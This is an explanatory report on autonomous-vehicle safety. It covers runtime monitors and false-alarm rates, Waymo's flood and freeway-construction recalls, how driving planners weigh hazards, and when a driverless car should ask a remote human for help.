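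A runtime monitor is software that checks the driving software while the car is moving. Aslam, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *Connected Dependability Cage*, tested two monitors on a Volkswagen ID.3 in a German car park. One monitor calculates a zone around the car from its speed, steering angle and braking distance, then compares the objects that a camera network and a lidar network find in that zone. In the test, a box with a picture of a car on it stood in the way. The camera network labelled it a truck, the lidar network gave it no label, and the car made an emergency stop.

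The other monitor looks for camera images unlike the training data. It stopped the car for a person lying on the road, a posture missing from the training data. After Aslam and colleagues added the recording to the training data, the network recognised the person and the monitor no longer raised an alarm. The team gave no error rates for these demonstrations and had not yet tested the planned switch to simpler backup software. With only two networks, a disagreement shows that at least one is wrong, but not which one. If both miss a thin ladder, they agree, and the monitor that compares them raises no alarm.

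The car can also compare its sensor data with a stored map. If the map shows a flat, marked lane where the lidar data has a gap and the camera detects no lines, something has changed since the survey. The cause could be floodwater or fresh asphalt, so the car needs other evidence to tell which.

A monitor can also compare how other road users move with how the software expected them to move. *Task-Relevant Failure Detection for Trajectory Predictors in Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) describes a monitor that counts an error only if it matters to the car's own plan. It raises an alarm when the outcome is among the worst 5% of those the software predicted. The method can keep either false alarms or misses below a strict limit, but not both. In one test, the version meant to keep misses below 5% exceeded that limit.

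### Why almost all the alarms are false

Suppose a monitor catches 95% of dangerous novelties and raises a false alarm in 5% of ordinary scenes, and one scene in 100,000 is dangerous. In 10 million scenes, 100 are dangerous and the monitor catches 95 of them. It also raises about 500,000 false alarms in the other 9,999,900. The share of alarms that are real is therefore:

95 ÷ (95 + 499,995) ≈ 0.02%

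That is about one in 5,300, even though the monitor is working properly. Ordinary scenes are so common that even a small error rate on them produces more false alarms than there are real dangers.

If a scene lasts ten seconds, a car passes through 360 an hour and raises 18 false alarms, or about one every three minutes. If every alarm triggered a help request, a fleet of 1,000 cars would send 18,000 an hour. At 30 seconds per request, 150 people would have to work without a break to answer them all and find the three or four real dangers each hour. For half the alarms to be real, the monitor could raise a false alarm in only about one ordinary scene in 105,000.

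According to *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022), Stefan Axelsson described the same arithmetic in 2000 for software that detects intruders in computer networks, and false-alarm rates in that field have improved only slightly since.

Requiring several alarms in a row can reduce false alarms. *LSRE* (2025) tested this in 30 minutes of normal driving in CARLA, a driving simulator, and cut the share of frames with a false alarm from 8.29% to 0.98%. The drive contained no dangerous events, so the test could not measure how many real alarms this requirement would delay or remove.

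The software can also raise an alarm only when two monitors both detect danger. If both have the error rates in the example and err independently, false alarms fall to 0.25% of ordinary scenes, and the pair still catches 90% of the dangers. About one alarm in 280 is then real, which is far better but still too low a rate to justify calling a human every time.

Proving that a monitor is good enough also takes a lot of driving. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) compares monitors at false-alarm rates from one every two minutes to two a minute. According to the paper, its 50 minutes of recorded driving are too short to measure a rate as low as one an hour.

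A monitor like the one in the example is more useful for triggering a minor response, such as easing off the accelerator and taking more scans. The car could then ask for help only if the alarm persists and the object is in its path. How readily it should ask depends on the downsides of a request.

### Vision-language models as monitors

A vision-language model learns from images and text together and can answer questions about a picture. Its training data probably includes ladders, even if the driving software's does not. Researchers hope that such models will also detect familiar objects in the wrong context, such as traffic lights being carried on a truck.

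In *Can VLMs Unlock Semantic Anomaly Detection?*, Brusnicki, Pop and colleagues (2025) asked more than 30 models whether single road photographs were anomalous. They then had some of the models describe the street, the signs and signals, the moving objects and the weather before answering. With this change and some tuning of the questions, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash caught 90% of the anomalies, up from 62%. The researchers also trained a small open model on about 4,000 photographs with human-checked labels so that it could answer in a single step.

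Runwal and colleagues proposed an observer that checks the last five seconds of video once or twice a second and can hand control to a backup system. They tested it on clips made for practising the British hazard perception test. To save time and memory, they also tried storing the model's numbers with 4 bits each instead of 16.

*Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies* (Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that checks whether a car responded correctly. The model takes a video that stops before the outcome, chooses the action the car should take, such as continuing or stopping, and compares it with what the car did. All 235 clips came from a video generator, though some were inspired by incidents on real roads.

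| Monitor | Tested on | Caught | False alarms | Time per check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brusnicki and colleagues, Gemini 2.0 Flash | Recorded photographs | 90% | about 14% | 17.8 s |
| Brusnicki and colleagues, small trained model | Recorded photographs | 91% | about 3% | 0.08 s |
| Runwal and colleagues, 16-bit model | Recorded video | 77% | 47% | 0.5 s |
| Runwal and colleagues, 4-bit model | Recorded video | 11% | 10% | 0.4 s |
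| Adejumo and colleagues | Generated video | 77% | 12% | 47 s (median, from a variant run) |

The false-alarm rates for Brusnicki and colleagues are calculated from the accuracy and detection rates they published. None of these monitors has run on a moving car. At 35 mph, a car would travel more than 700 m in the 47 seconds that Adejumo and colleagues' system takes, and they do not claim that it could work in real time. The model that takes half a second is fast enough to be useful, but it raised an alarm in almost half of the ordinary clips.

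Runwal and colleagues say that their system meets their goal of at least 80% precision, the share of alarms that are real. They base this on a separate test on still images, 79% of which showed damaged roads, so a monitor that raised an alarm for every image would have had 79% precision. On the video clips, their system's precision was 38%. If only one scene in 100,000 were dangerous, even the small model from Brusnicki and colleagues would have a precision of about 0.03%.

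The results of Adejumo and colleagues also obscure how much worse the monitor was at catching the error a driverless car most needs to catch, which is ignoring a real hazard, such as a fire hose across the lane. In a variant of their main test, the monitor caught only 19 of 40 of these errors, compared with 65 of 70 cases in which the car overreacted to something harmless, such as a picture of a stop sign.

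A car could run a fast check constantly and use the slower model only when that check raises an alarm. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes a similar system called AESOP, which compares the current situation with past experience before a language model helps choose a response. This would save computing, but the language model would not run when the fast check missed a danger. Koopman expects large pretrained models to handle more edge cases, but not to make robotaxis acceptably safe on their own anytime soon.

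### Known oddities and new ones

A common objection to monitors is that engineers can train them only on oddities they already know about, when the unknown ones are the danger. Adejumo and colleagues found evidence for this when they trained their model further on their own clips. It was right 93.6% of the time on new versions of scenarios from its training, but only about 73% of the time on unfamiliar ones. It had scored 82% before this extra training, which therefore made it worse on unfamiliar scenarios. The small model from Brusnicki and colleagues may have a similar weakness, because its training and test photographs came from the same collection.

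Some detectors are trained only on normal scenes and treat any departure from them as suspicious. They need no list of unusual things to look for, but they may raise false alarms for harmless ones, such as a parade float. *AD4AD* (2026) tested eight of these detectors on AnoVox, a simulated driving dataset, and its examples include both failures and successes.

Arguably, a car with good perception and sensible limits on where and when it drives should not need to rely heavily on a monitor. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) notes that perception should ideally work reliably everywhere within the operational design domain, which would make a monitor unnecessary. If a company keeps its cars off motorways and out of heavy rain, they will meet fewer surprises.

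Independent checks can also catch errors even if nobody predicted their cause. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) sets a target of one accident caused by a sensing error per billion hours of driving. By its calculation, confirming this directly would take more than a billion hours of driving, about as much as 3.3 million cars do in a year. If two systems failed independently, each in one hour out of 32,000, both would fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. Engineers could test each system with far less driving.

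The reply is convincing for errors that affect only one sensor, such as a camera mistaking a poster for a truck. It is weaker for low debris and standing water, which are difficult for cameras, lidar and radar to detect, so the sensors' failures are unlikely to be independent. Limits on the operating domain do not remove these hazards, since a ladder can fall onto a dry street at noon and a water main can burst in good weather.

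## Detecting a hazard and driving on: flooded roads and closed freeway lanes

The planner is the part of an ADS that decides where and how fast to drive. It receives the objects and surfaces that the perception software has detected, usually with a measure of confidence in each, and chooses a single movement for the car. The planner can give too little weight to a hazard that the software has detected. According to Waymo, a car in San Antonio detected floodwater, slowed down and drove on.

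### How a planner weighs one hazard against another

Several times a second, a typical planner generates many possible movements for the next few seconds, such as braking gently in the lane or moving left at the same speed. It predicts how other road users would respond to each one and adds up the disadvantages in a single cost:

J(τ) = Σᵢ wᵢ cᵢ(τ)

Here τ is one possible movement, and cᵢ measures how bad it is in one respect, such as collision risk, harsh braking or delay. The weight wᵢ sets how much that respect counts. The planner picks the movement with the lowest total. Engineers can also add absolute rules, such as discarding any movement that would hit a pedestrian, however good it is in other respects. Some newer planners learn from recordings of human driving and contain no written list of weights, but they still have to make the same trade-offs.

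Suppose a car travelling at 40 mph detects water across its lane, and p is the probability that the water is too deep to cross. The penalty for entering deep water is 100 points at full speed and 60 at reduced speed. Slowing down adds a 1-point penalty for the delay, and stopping in the lane adds 10 points because another vehicle may rear-end the car. These values are illustrative, since Waymo's recall reports contain no such figures.

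| Movement | Cost | p = 2% | p = 12% | p = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed and cross | 100p | 2 | 12 | 30 |
| Slow down and cross | 60p + 1 | 2.2 | 8.2 | 19 |
| Stop in the lane | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The car keeps its speed when p is below 2.5%, slows down and crosses when p is between 2.5% and 15%, and stops when p is above 15%. At 12%, for example, it drives slowly into water that it has detected.

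The 60-point penalty for entering deep water slowly may be too low. Slowing down helps a car keep its grip on a thin film of water, but a strong enough current can carry a car away at any speed. If the penalty were 100 points however slowly the car went, crossing at a 12% chance of deep water would have an expected penalty of 13 points, and stopping, at 10 points, would be the better choice. The penalty for stopping may also be too high. If it were 5 points, the car would stop at 12%.

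Alternatively, the penalties may be sensible and the 12% probability wrong, because the sensors gave little indication of the depth. That would be a fault in perception, whereas wrong penalties would be a fault in the planner. Either way, a bystander would see the car slow down and drive into the water.

### How a car came to drive past school buses it had stopped for

The clearest account of a wrong priority in Waymo's filings concerns school buses. American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus while its red lights flash and its stop arm is out. In December 2025, Waymo explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) why some of its cars had stopped for a bus, or begun to, and then driven on too early.

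Waymo had designed the ADS to avoid holding up buses and other priority vehicles. If the system calculated that it might be in the bus's way, it drove on to clear the road while the lights were still flashing. In the first known case, on September 22, 2025, a car detected a bus and slowed to 5 mph, but then prioritized the less important aim of clearing the road and continued before the stop arm had folded back.

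This feature had been in the software for some time without causing the problem. A release dated August 20, 2025, changed how the ADS predicted the movements of other road users, after which the ADS sometimes concluded that it was blocking the bus. A ranking of priorities that has worked for years can therefore become dangerous when another part of the software changes.

Waymo changed the ranking so that its cars no longer put clearing the way ahead of staying stopped for a bus, and updated all 3,067 affected vehicles by November 17, 2025. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked. Most of the violations came after Waymo said it had installed the fix, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

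### San Antonio, April 20, 2026

On April 20, 2026, 4.42 inches (112 mm) of rain fell at San Antonio's airport, according to KSAT's *Waymo temporarily pauses San Antonio operations after vehicle entered flooded road* (2026). An empty Waymo taxi reached a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. Waymo wrote in its NHTSA filing that the car "detected potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed". The water swept the car into Salado Creek, according to AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026). Nobody was hurt.

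By Waymo's account, the car misjudged the hazard. The word "potentially" doesn't specify the system's estimate of the probability that the water was too deep. If the estimate was 60% and the car still drove on, its planner was badly flawed, but if it was 6%, the main problem may have been that the car lacked a way to estimate depth.

Waymo defined the defect as a tendency to slow but not stop for water of this kind on higher-speed roads. A planner could behave differently on such roads because a stopped car there is in more danger from the traffic behind it. In the example above, the penalty for stopping might be 10 points on a fast road and 5 on a quiet street, so at 12% the car would keep driving on the fast road but stop on the quiet street.

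Another possible explanation is that the software detected the water too late. With the reaction time and braking assumed earlier for the concrete block, a car needs about 45 m to stop from 40 mph but only 19 m from 25 mph. If the software recognised water only at 30 m, the car could stop in time on the slower road but not on the faster one. Waymo used the verb "proceeded" in its filing, which fits a decision to cross better than an inability to stop in time, but a single verb is weak evidence.

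Waymo does not say in the report whether the car requested help. The system had registered that the water might be impassable, which is a good reason to ask a human. If the car sent no request, it missed a reason to send one as well as misjudging the hazard. If it did send one, the reply may have been wrong or too late.

The recall covered all 3,791 Waymo vehicles then capable of driving without a human on board. All of them had the software, but the figure doesn't show how many entered floodwater. Waymo's chronology describes only the April 20 incident, which was the second flood-related incident involving the company's San Antonio cars within a month, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 robotaxis*.

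### A remedy made of weather limits and map changes

On the day of the accident, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to restrict its cars from driving where and when they were more likely to meet a flooded, higher-speed road. Such measures might, for example, close a low-lying road to the fleet while heavy rain is forecast.

These measures narrow the operational design domain, making a car less likely to meet deep water on a fast road. Nothing in the filing indicates that they changed what the planner does if the car meets deep water anyway. A Waymo spokesperson described the problem to the Los Angeles Times as "an area of improvement regarding untraversable flooded lanes" (*Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars*, 2026), and the company said it was working on further software safeguards.

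NHTSA did not accept the restrictions as a full remedy. In a May 11 letter, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), it told Waymo that the company had not supplied a remedy and had to describe one in an amended report. It is unclear whether Waymo has done so. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026), published on November 23, looked back on the recall and mentioned the weather limits and the safeguards that Waymo had said it was developing, but no finished remedy.

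### Atlanta, May 20, 2026

A month after the San Antonio accident, another empty Waymo car drove into a flooded road in Atlanta and got stuck. According to Claims Journal (2026), it reached the water before the National Weather Service issued any alert about possible flash floods. Waymo told a local newspaper that such alerts are only one input to its weather monitoring, and that the storm was unpredicted and rapid. A limit that depends on forecasts cannot protect a car from a flood that is not forecast in time.

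The measures in Waymo's filing were limits on when and where its cars could drive, and in Atlanta they failed to keep cars away from floods. Waymo had not yet deployed its final remedy, so the episode did not test it. The Next Web's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* is therefore misleading when it describes the flooding as a problem that "a software patch failed to fix".

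Rachael Knudsen, a video journalist at The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, was riding in a different Waymo car that day, and her usual 20-minute commute took two and a half hours. She told the newspaper for *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026) that the car first got stuck when it tried to pull over for safety and turned into a flooded church car park. About 15 minutes later, it drove into a flooded road at normal speed, jerked, stopped for five to ten minutes and then got out by itself. Finally, it got stuck under a bridge after taking the right lane, which had more water, although traffic in the left lane was getting through more easily.

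Her three stops probably did not all have the same cause. At the church, the car apparently tried to reach a minimal risk condition but chose a bad place to stop. It may have missed the water in the car park or judged it less dangerous than staying on the road.

Unlike the car in San Antonio, the car on the flooded road did not slow down. That suggests it failed to detect the hazard, and the software may have mistaken deep water for a puddle. However, Knudsen was judging the speed from a passenger seat, and a car can also keep its speed after detecting a hazard if its planner assigns the hazard too low a probability.

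The other cars' progress under the bridge was evidence that the left lane was shallower. Either the software did not infer depth from their progress, or it did and the planner chose the right lane for another reason, such as an upcoming turn. The car's route and its record of the water could show which happened.

The Atlanta Journal-Constitution also reported Knudsen's statement that a customer service agent had to reverse the car out of the car park and again from under the bridge. Waymo replied that nobody can drive its cars remotely. A spokesperson said its staff can suggest manoeuvres and provide information, but the ADS is always in control. The two accounts could both be accurate if an agent suggested reversing and the ADS carried it out, since a passenger would have seen only that the car reversed after she spoke to someone.

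Waymo told the newspaper that it would improve its system's ability to "detect and avoid flash flood conditions", which involves both perception and planning. It did not answer a question about how a car would respond to flooding from another cause, such as a broken water main. It later suspended service in Atlanta and five other southern cities while storms continued.

### San Francisco, November 18, 2026

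On November 18, downtown San Francisco received 58.7 mm of rain, the most for that date since 1918, according to Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026). The city's mayor said at least five Waymo cars stopped in flooded streets. Waymo said it had monitored the storm for hours and reduced the number of cars in service. It paused service at about 11 a.m. and resumed it the next day.

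At about 10:20 that morning, water was spouting from manholes on Oak Street and had flooded two of its lanes. *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) describes a Waymo car that stopped in front of the spouting water and blocked one of the few lanes still passable. Other drivers had to steer into deeper water to get round it, according to a San Francisco Chronicle report quoted in Slashdot's *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded* (2026).

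This is the opposite of the San Antonio error. The car most likely detected the water and weighted it so heavily that it would not cross even a shallow stretch. Stopping was defensible at first, since water pressure can lift a manhole cover and leave an open shaft below the surface. Staying there was harder to defend once it forced other cars through deeper water.

The same planning example can produce this behaviour. If the penalty for entering deep water is 500 points at any speed, the car stops whenever p is above 2%, so it will refuse many puddles it could cross safely. The 10-point penalty for stopping covers only the risk to one car from the traffic behind it. It leaves out the drivers who swerve into deeper water and the extra congestion when several cars from the same fleet stop on the same morning. Waymo has not disclosed whether it made its cars more cautious about water after May,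 so the San Francisco stops may have had another cause.

A second car was blocking traffic in a flooded part of Bayshore Boulevard, and CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* described it as disabled. It may have driven into the water and stalled, which would suggest that it failed to detect the water or misjudged the danger. It may equally have stopped on a wet road before the water rose around it, and a photograph taken afterwards would not show which had happened.

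Amy Gutierrez's car stopped suddenly at Fell Street and Masonic Avenue, where rainwater was running along the road. She contacted customer support, and three specialists in turn spent half an hour trying to get the car into the right-hand lane. The car probably stopped because of the water, but its inability to leave suggests a separate problem with finding a safe path or carrying out the specialists' instructions.

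Edward Frazer wrote that his car had pulled over more than ten times in an hour and a half, and that he could no longer reach support. If the car was out of the way each time, its caution delayed him but did little harm to anyone else. He and Gutierrez called the company as passengers, and their calls do not show whether either car had requested help itself.

Human drivers misjudged the floods too. The fire department rescued two people stranded in their cars that morning, and the water near Harrison Street reportedly reached about three feet (90 cm). Before the next storm, on November 23, Waymo paused its Bay Area service at 4 a.m. rather than wait for streets to flood. Pausing early keeps the cars out of the water whatever their planning software would do, but it leaves the city without the service whenever the forecast is bad.

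### Thirteen freeway entries and an "and/or"

Road crews mark a closed lane with signs, cones and flashing lights. A car has to recognize that these objects together close the lane, though it doesn't have to estimate a depth as it does on a flooded road. Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles in June 2026 because some had driven into freeway construction zones at speed. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (NHTSA, 2026), which Waymo filed, describes 13 such entries, six in Phoenix and seven in the San Francisco Bay Area.

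Waymo said that in Phoenix, one car on April 11 and five on April 19 "did not recognize and drove past ramp closure signs". It does not explain whether the software missed the signs or detected them but did not connect them with the ramp. Crews had planned these closures, so up-to-date maps could have kept the cars off the ramps even if the cameras had missed every sign.

On May 18, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane next to their own. Waymo says the ADS gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway "and/or" did not recognise the construction zone. That wording allows for the cause to have differed from car to car.

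A car may steer through a gap between two cones on its right, into a closed lane, to avoid a lorry drifting towards it from the left. It could make this same movement either because the software has identified the lane as closed but the planner attaches only a small penalty to entering it, or because the software has detected each cone as a small obstacle but not that the row closes the lane, so the planner attaches no penalty at all.

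A swerve could explain why a car entered the zone, but not why it kept driving there at speed. Elliot Slade, who rode through a construction zone that month, told CBS News that there were signs, lights and police in the distance, and that the car sped up (*California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). If he is right, his car either did not detect the construction zone or did not treat it as a reason to slow down. The "other freeway hazards" that Waymo mentions remain unidentified.

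In *Waymo is recalling almost 3,900 robotaxis for driving into freeway construction zones*, Jacobs treats the recall mainly as a problem of priorities and cites closed ramps as one restriction the system failed to take fully into account. That explanation may apply to the seven Bay Area cars, but only to them, because Waymo blamed the Phoenix incidents on a failure of recognition alone.

### What Waymo changed, and the entries in November

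In the first version of the freeway report, sent to NHTSA on June 17, Waymo promised software improvements and "additional operational protocols" but gave few details. According to the amended version of July 2, Waymo began updating the software on June 16, started to return to freeways on June 25 and had updated every vehicle capable of driverless operation by June 29.

The new software is meant to recognise construction zones better and to rank them more appropriately against other hazards. It also slows the car when the system detects that it may be in such a zone. Slowing before the system is certain gives it more time to determine where the car is. But this does not help if the system classifies the zone as an ordinary lane.

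Waymo also made operational changes to identify planned closures better, which addresses the Phoenix cases. The same changes "enable more Remote Assistance capability" when a car has entered a freeway construction zone. As described, this extra help is a way to get the car out and would not prevent it from entering. Waymo does not explain what more staff can now do or whether the car alerts them itself. It also does not mention whether any of the 13 cars had asked for help.

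The remedy improves both recognition and priorities, so it doesn't show which was at fault in the Bay Area. Changing both was sensible for safety, but even if the entries had stopped, nobody outside the company would have known which change had stopped them.

On November 5, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on another freeway, according to the Associated Press report *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* in The Straits Times. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways on November 11, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then suspended freeway driving in its other markets.

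The Burlingame entries mean the June remedy did not cover every case. The updated software may have failed to recognise a type of closure, or may still have ranked hazards wrongly in some situations. On November 19, Waymo filed a new recall for cars that may enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving in it. It attributed the problem to unusual circumstances and said no collisions or injuries had occurred. It was still working on the remedy.

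Waymo filed another recall that day over intersections where police direct traffic. One of its cars had followed an officer's directions, then had a collision after something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. A planner therefore also has to determine how long an instruction or hazard still applies after the sensors stop detecting it.

### What would settle the cause

Recall report forms have a field for the cause of the defect, which Waymo left blank in its flood, freeway and school bus reports. In the school bus report, it explained the cause elsewhere on the form, including which software release triggered the behaviour. Waymo could have described the San Antonio incident in similar detail. Its flood report shows that the car detected water that might be impassable and did not stop, but doesn't explain why.

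Engineers could answer that question from the car's logs if they contain the system's estimate of the danger, the distance at which it first detected the water and the penalties it assigned to the movements it rejected. If the estimate was high and the car drove on, the planner's penalties need correcting. If the estimate was low, the system needs better information about depth. If the car first detected the water 20 m ahead, it needs to detect it sooner or drive more slowly in heavy rain.

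Each of the seven Bay Area entries has to be explained separately, by checking the car's logs for whether the software had marked the lane as closed before the car crossed the line of cones. If so, the software recognized the closure but gave it the wrong priority; otherwise, it failed to recognize the closure. Waymo may well have worked this out for each car before it designed the remedy, but in the report it gives a single explanation for all seven.

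## When the car should ask a human

The Waymo car in San Antonio detected water that it might not be able to cross. Besides driving on or waiting for the water to drain, it could have stopped and asked a human to look at the road. Whether asking is worthwhile depends on how dangerous the hazard may be, how much the delay matters and how reliable the human's answer is. Even a car that weighs these factors correctly may not ask if its estimate of the danger is too low.

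### What prompts a request

In February and March 2026, seven companies described their remote assistance in letters to Senator Edward J. Markey. Several mentioned blocked roads. For example, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) says that Aurora's driverless lorries may ask about an unusual road closure. *Smart Choices*, by the robotaxi developer Motional, lists other reasons a car may stop and need help, including a blocked sensor and a road where the car can continue only by breaking a traffic rule, such as by crossing a lane divider. Motional explains elsewhere that if another vehicle is stuck in a junction, the car contacts an agent once it is clear that the vehicle isn't moving.

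A car can also ask for help when it is unsure about a scene. Waymo wrote in its letter to the senator that its cars ask in ambiguous situations where more context may help, "even if the ADS can confidently proceed". Some requests are narrow questions, such as whether the car is empty or clean, or what the signals on a school bus are doing. In others, the car seeks approval for a plan. At May Mobility, another developer, agents can approve a manoeuvre the car proposes that falls outside its pre-approved behaviour.

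At Tesla, either the car or a passenger can ask for help, and the passenger can talk to the operator over an audio link. A passenger can therefore alert staff to a flooded road that the software has missed. The car in San Antonio was empty, so no passenger could call for help.

After a collision, Waymo aims to alert its staff within about 100 milliseconds so they can confirm it, but the car pulls over whether or not they do. This way, a damaged car doesn't sit in traffic waiting for an answer. However, the car must check for itself that nobody is trapped underneath, which a Cruise car failed to do in 2023.

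None of the letters gives the level of confidence or danger at which a car asks for help, so outsiders know which kinds of situation lead to a request but not how readily the car asks for help in each.

### Asking on the move and asking after a stop

Motional's agents generally step in when a car has stopped and does not set off again, and most of their exchanges take place while the car is stationary or moving very slowly. A Waymo car keeps making its own driving decisions while it waits for an answer. Waymo said that its cars resolve the "vast majority" of their requests before an agent replies. For example, a car might ask whether a row of cones closes its lane, then find the answer itself when it gets close enough to read a sign.

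If the car asks for help while it is still moving, it loses little time, but it must be able to stay safe if the answer is late. Stopping first gives the human time to think, but the car may be in other people's way.

Asking a human does not help with a hazard that is only seconds away. Waymo acknowledged that its requests are not meant for avoiding collisions in real time, and that an answer takes "a matter of seconds" on average. Transmission accounts for little of that time. The median one-way delay is about 150 milliseconds to Waymo's American centres and 250 milliseconds to those in the Philippines. A car at 40 mph covers about 4.5 m in 250 milliseconds.

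Most of the delay comes from the human operator. Experts interviewed for *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025) said that an operator has to check and confirm the notification, connect to the car and assess the situation before helping. As with the ladder, the car would have to start braking before it got an answer.

*Introducing ROADS* (2025), a study of remote control at roadworks, cites research by Cummings and colleagues, who consider it unsafe to expect a remote operator to take over a fast-moving car within seconds. That limits remote driving to cars travelling below 10 mph and cars that have already pulled over. *Introducing ROADS* proposes that delays matter less for remote assistance, since the ADS keeps driving. This is reasonable for steering and braking, but an assistant still needs time to understand the scene.

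SAE International presents remote assistance as a way to continue a trip. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) objects that a situation the automated driving system (ADS) cannot manage could itself involve unreasonable risk. This is another reason for the car to slow or stop before asking for help.

### A rule for when to ask

Suppose that driving on will cause harm with probability p, and that the harm would cost H. On average, driving on costs pH. Stopping to ask costs D, which covers the delay and the human's time. There is also a chance, e, that the human wrongly clears the car to proceed when the hazard is real, which adds epH. Asking is cheaper when:

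pH > D + epH

Subtracting epH from both sides and dividing by H(1 − e) gives the threshold:

p > D / (H(1 − e))

For illustration, if H is $50,000, D is $5 and e is 0.1, the threshold is 5 ÷ 45,000, or 1 in 9,000.

| Probability of harm | Average cost of driving on | Average cost of stopping to ask |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | $0.50 | $5.05 |
| 1 in 9,000 | $5.56 | $5.56 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $50 | $10 |
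| 1 in 100 | $500 | $55 |

The threshold is low because the harm costs 10,000 times as much as the delay. It rises in direct proportion to the cost of delay, so if the delay cost $50 per request, the threshold would be 1 in 900. The human's reliability makes less difference. Even if the human wrongly cleared the car half the time, the threshold would rise only to 1 in 5,000.

Small changes in that cost can reverse the decision. In the earlier example, about one in 5,300 of the monitor's alarms was real. If each real danger would cause $50,000 of harm, ignoring an alarm costs $9.50 on average. When D is $5, asking costs $5.95, so the car should ask every time, even though more than 99.9% of its requests would be unnecessary. When D is $10, asking costs $10.95, so the car should drive on. Two companies with identical software could therefore reasonably choose opposite policies if their values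 of D differ.

The rule leaves out some of the car's options, such as steering around the object or slowing down to get a better view. Its threshold also depends heavily on the value placed on serious injuries. If the possible harm is a death, valued at $10 million, the threshold falls to 1 in 1.8 million. Engineers would struggle to show that software can estimate such small probabilities reliably.

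### When the rule works but the estimate is wrong

Suppose the car is approaching the fallen ladder, and the true probability of harm is 1 in 100. The software has mislabelled the ladder as flattened cardboard and estimates the probability at 1 in 100,000. That is below the threshold of 1 in 9,000, so the car follows the rule and drives on without sending a request. With the correct estimate, it would have compared $500 with $55 and stopped to ask.

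To a bystander, this looks like a failure to ask for help, but it is actually a missed detection.

In a missed request, the software might correctly estimate the danger at 1 in 100, but the engineers might have priced each delay at $900, which raises the threshold for asking a human to 1 in 50. The car would again drive over the ladder without contacting anyone. An investigator could tell the two cases apart only if the car had recorded its estimate and the threshold it was using.

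The remedies also differ. If the engineers have given the delay too much weight, they can correct the weight. If the estimate is wrong, the software needs better perception or an independent check on its confidence. Lowering the threshold far enough to catch this ladder would make the car ask about anything with a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing harm, which might include much of an ordinary street.

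Waymo's description of the San Antonio water as "potentially untraversable" suggests an estimate well above 1 in 9,000. By this rule, even a 1 in 100 chance of $50,000 in harm would justify stopping to ask if the stop cost no more than $450.

### Selective prediction and learning to defer

Selective prediction is one of two general methods for deciding when software should leave a decision to someone else. The software withholds its answer when that answer is likely to be wrong. Engineers measure its coverage (the share of cases it answers) and its error rate on those cases. Suppose software labels 1,000 objects and gets 40 wrong, an error rate of 4%. If it withholds the 100 labels with the lowest confidence scores, and these include 25 of the errors, its coverage falls to 90% and its error rate falls to 15 in 900, or about 1.7%.

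An error count gives every error the same weight, even though some are more serious than others. *Risk-Aware Selective Multimodal Driver Monitoring with Driver-State World Modeling* (2026) describes software that watches human drivers for dangerous states. According to the paper, missing such a state can be worse than withholding an answer and triggering a safety response. Errors about debris also differ in seriousness, as the example of the bag and the concrete block showed.

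Selective prediction does not consider whether anyone else would do better. Learning to defer does, by training the software on human answers as well as correct ones. In simplified form, the software hands over a case when:

P(human is wrong) + c < P(software is wrong)

Here c is the penalty for asking, as a fraction of the penalty for an error. The rule for stopping to ask has the same form, with ep as the chance of a harmful human error and D/H as the penalty for asking. Unlike that rule, learning to defer estimates the human's reliability separately for each kind of scene.

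On a flooded street at night, the software might have a 30% chance of misjudging the depth, and a human looking at dark video a 35% chance. Selective prediction would probably withhold the software's answer. Learning to defer would not pass the question to the human, who is more likely to be wrong, so the car would have to stop or turn round. If the software is wrong 10% of the time at a closed lane and the human 1%, asking makes sense when c, the penalty for asking, is below 9%.

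To learn these differences, the software needs many past cases in which humans answered and someone later determined the correct answer. A fleet soon collects enough cases for double-parked vans, but not for ladders or floods. People's reliability can also change, for example as they tire. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) is about adapting to such changes. Neither method is likely to help when the software is confidently wrong, as it was about the ladder.

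### Experiments in which a machine chose when to ask

*Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026) tested a robot's requests for help with real people. Twenty participants, mostly novices, supervised a four-legged robot as it explored an outdoor area, while also checking images of objects it had found. One of the three ten-minute sessions had no alerts. In another, the robot sent an alert when it had barely moved for 12 seconds or had covered no new ground for ten seconds. In the third, alerts were based on a policy learned from 134 simulated runs. The policy predicted how well the robot would do alone and how much a human would help.

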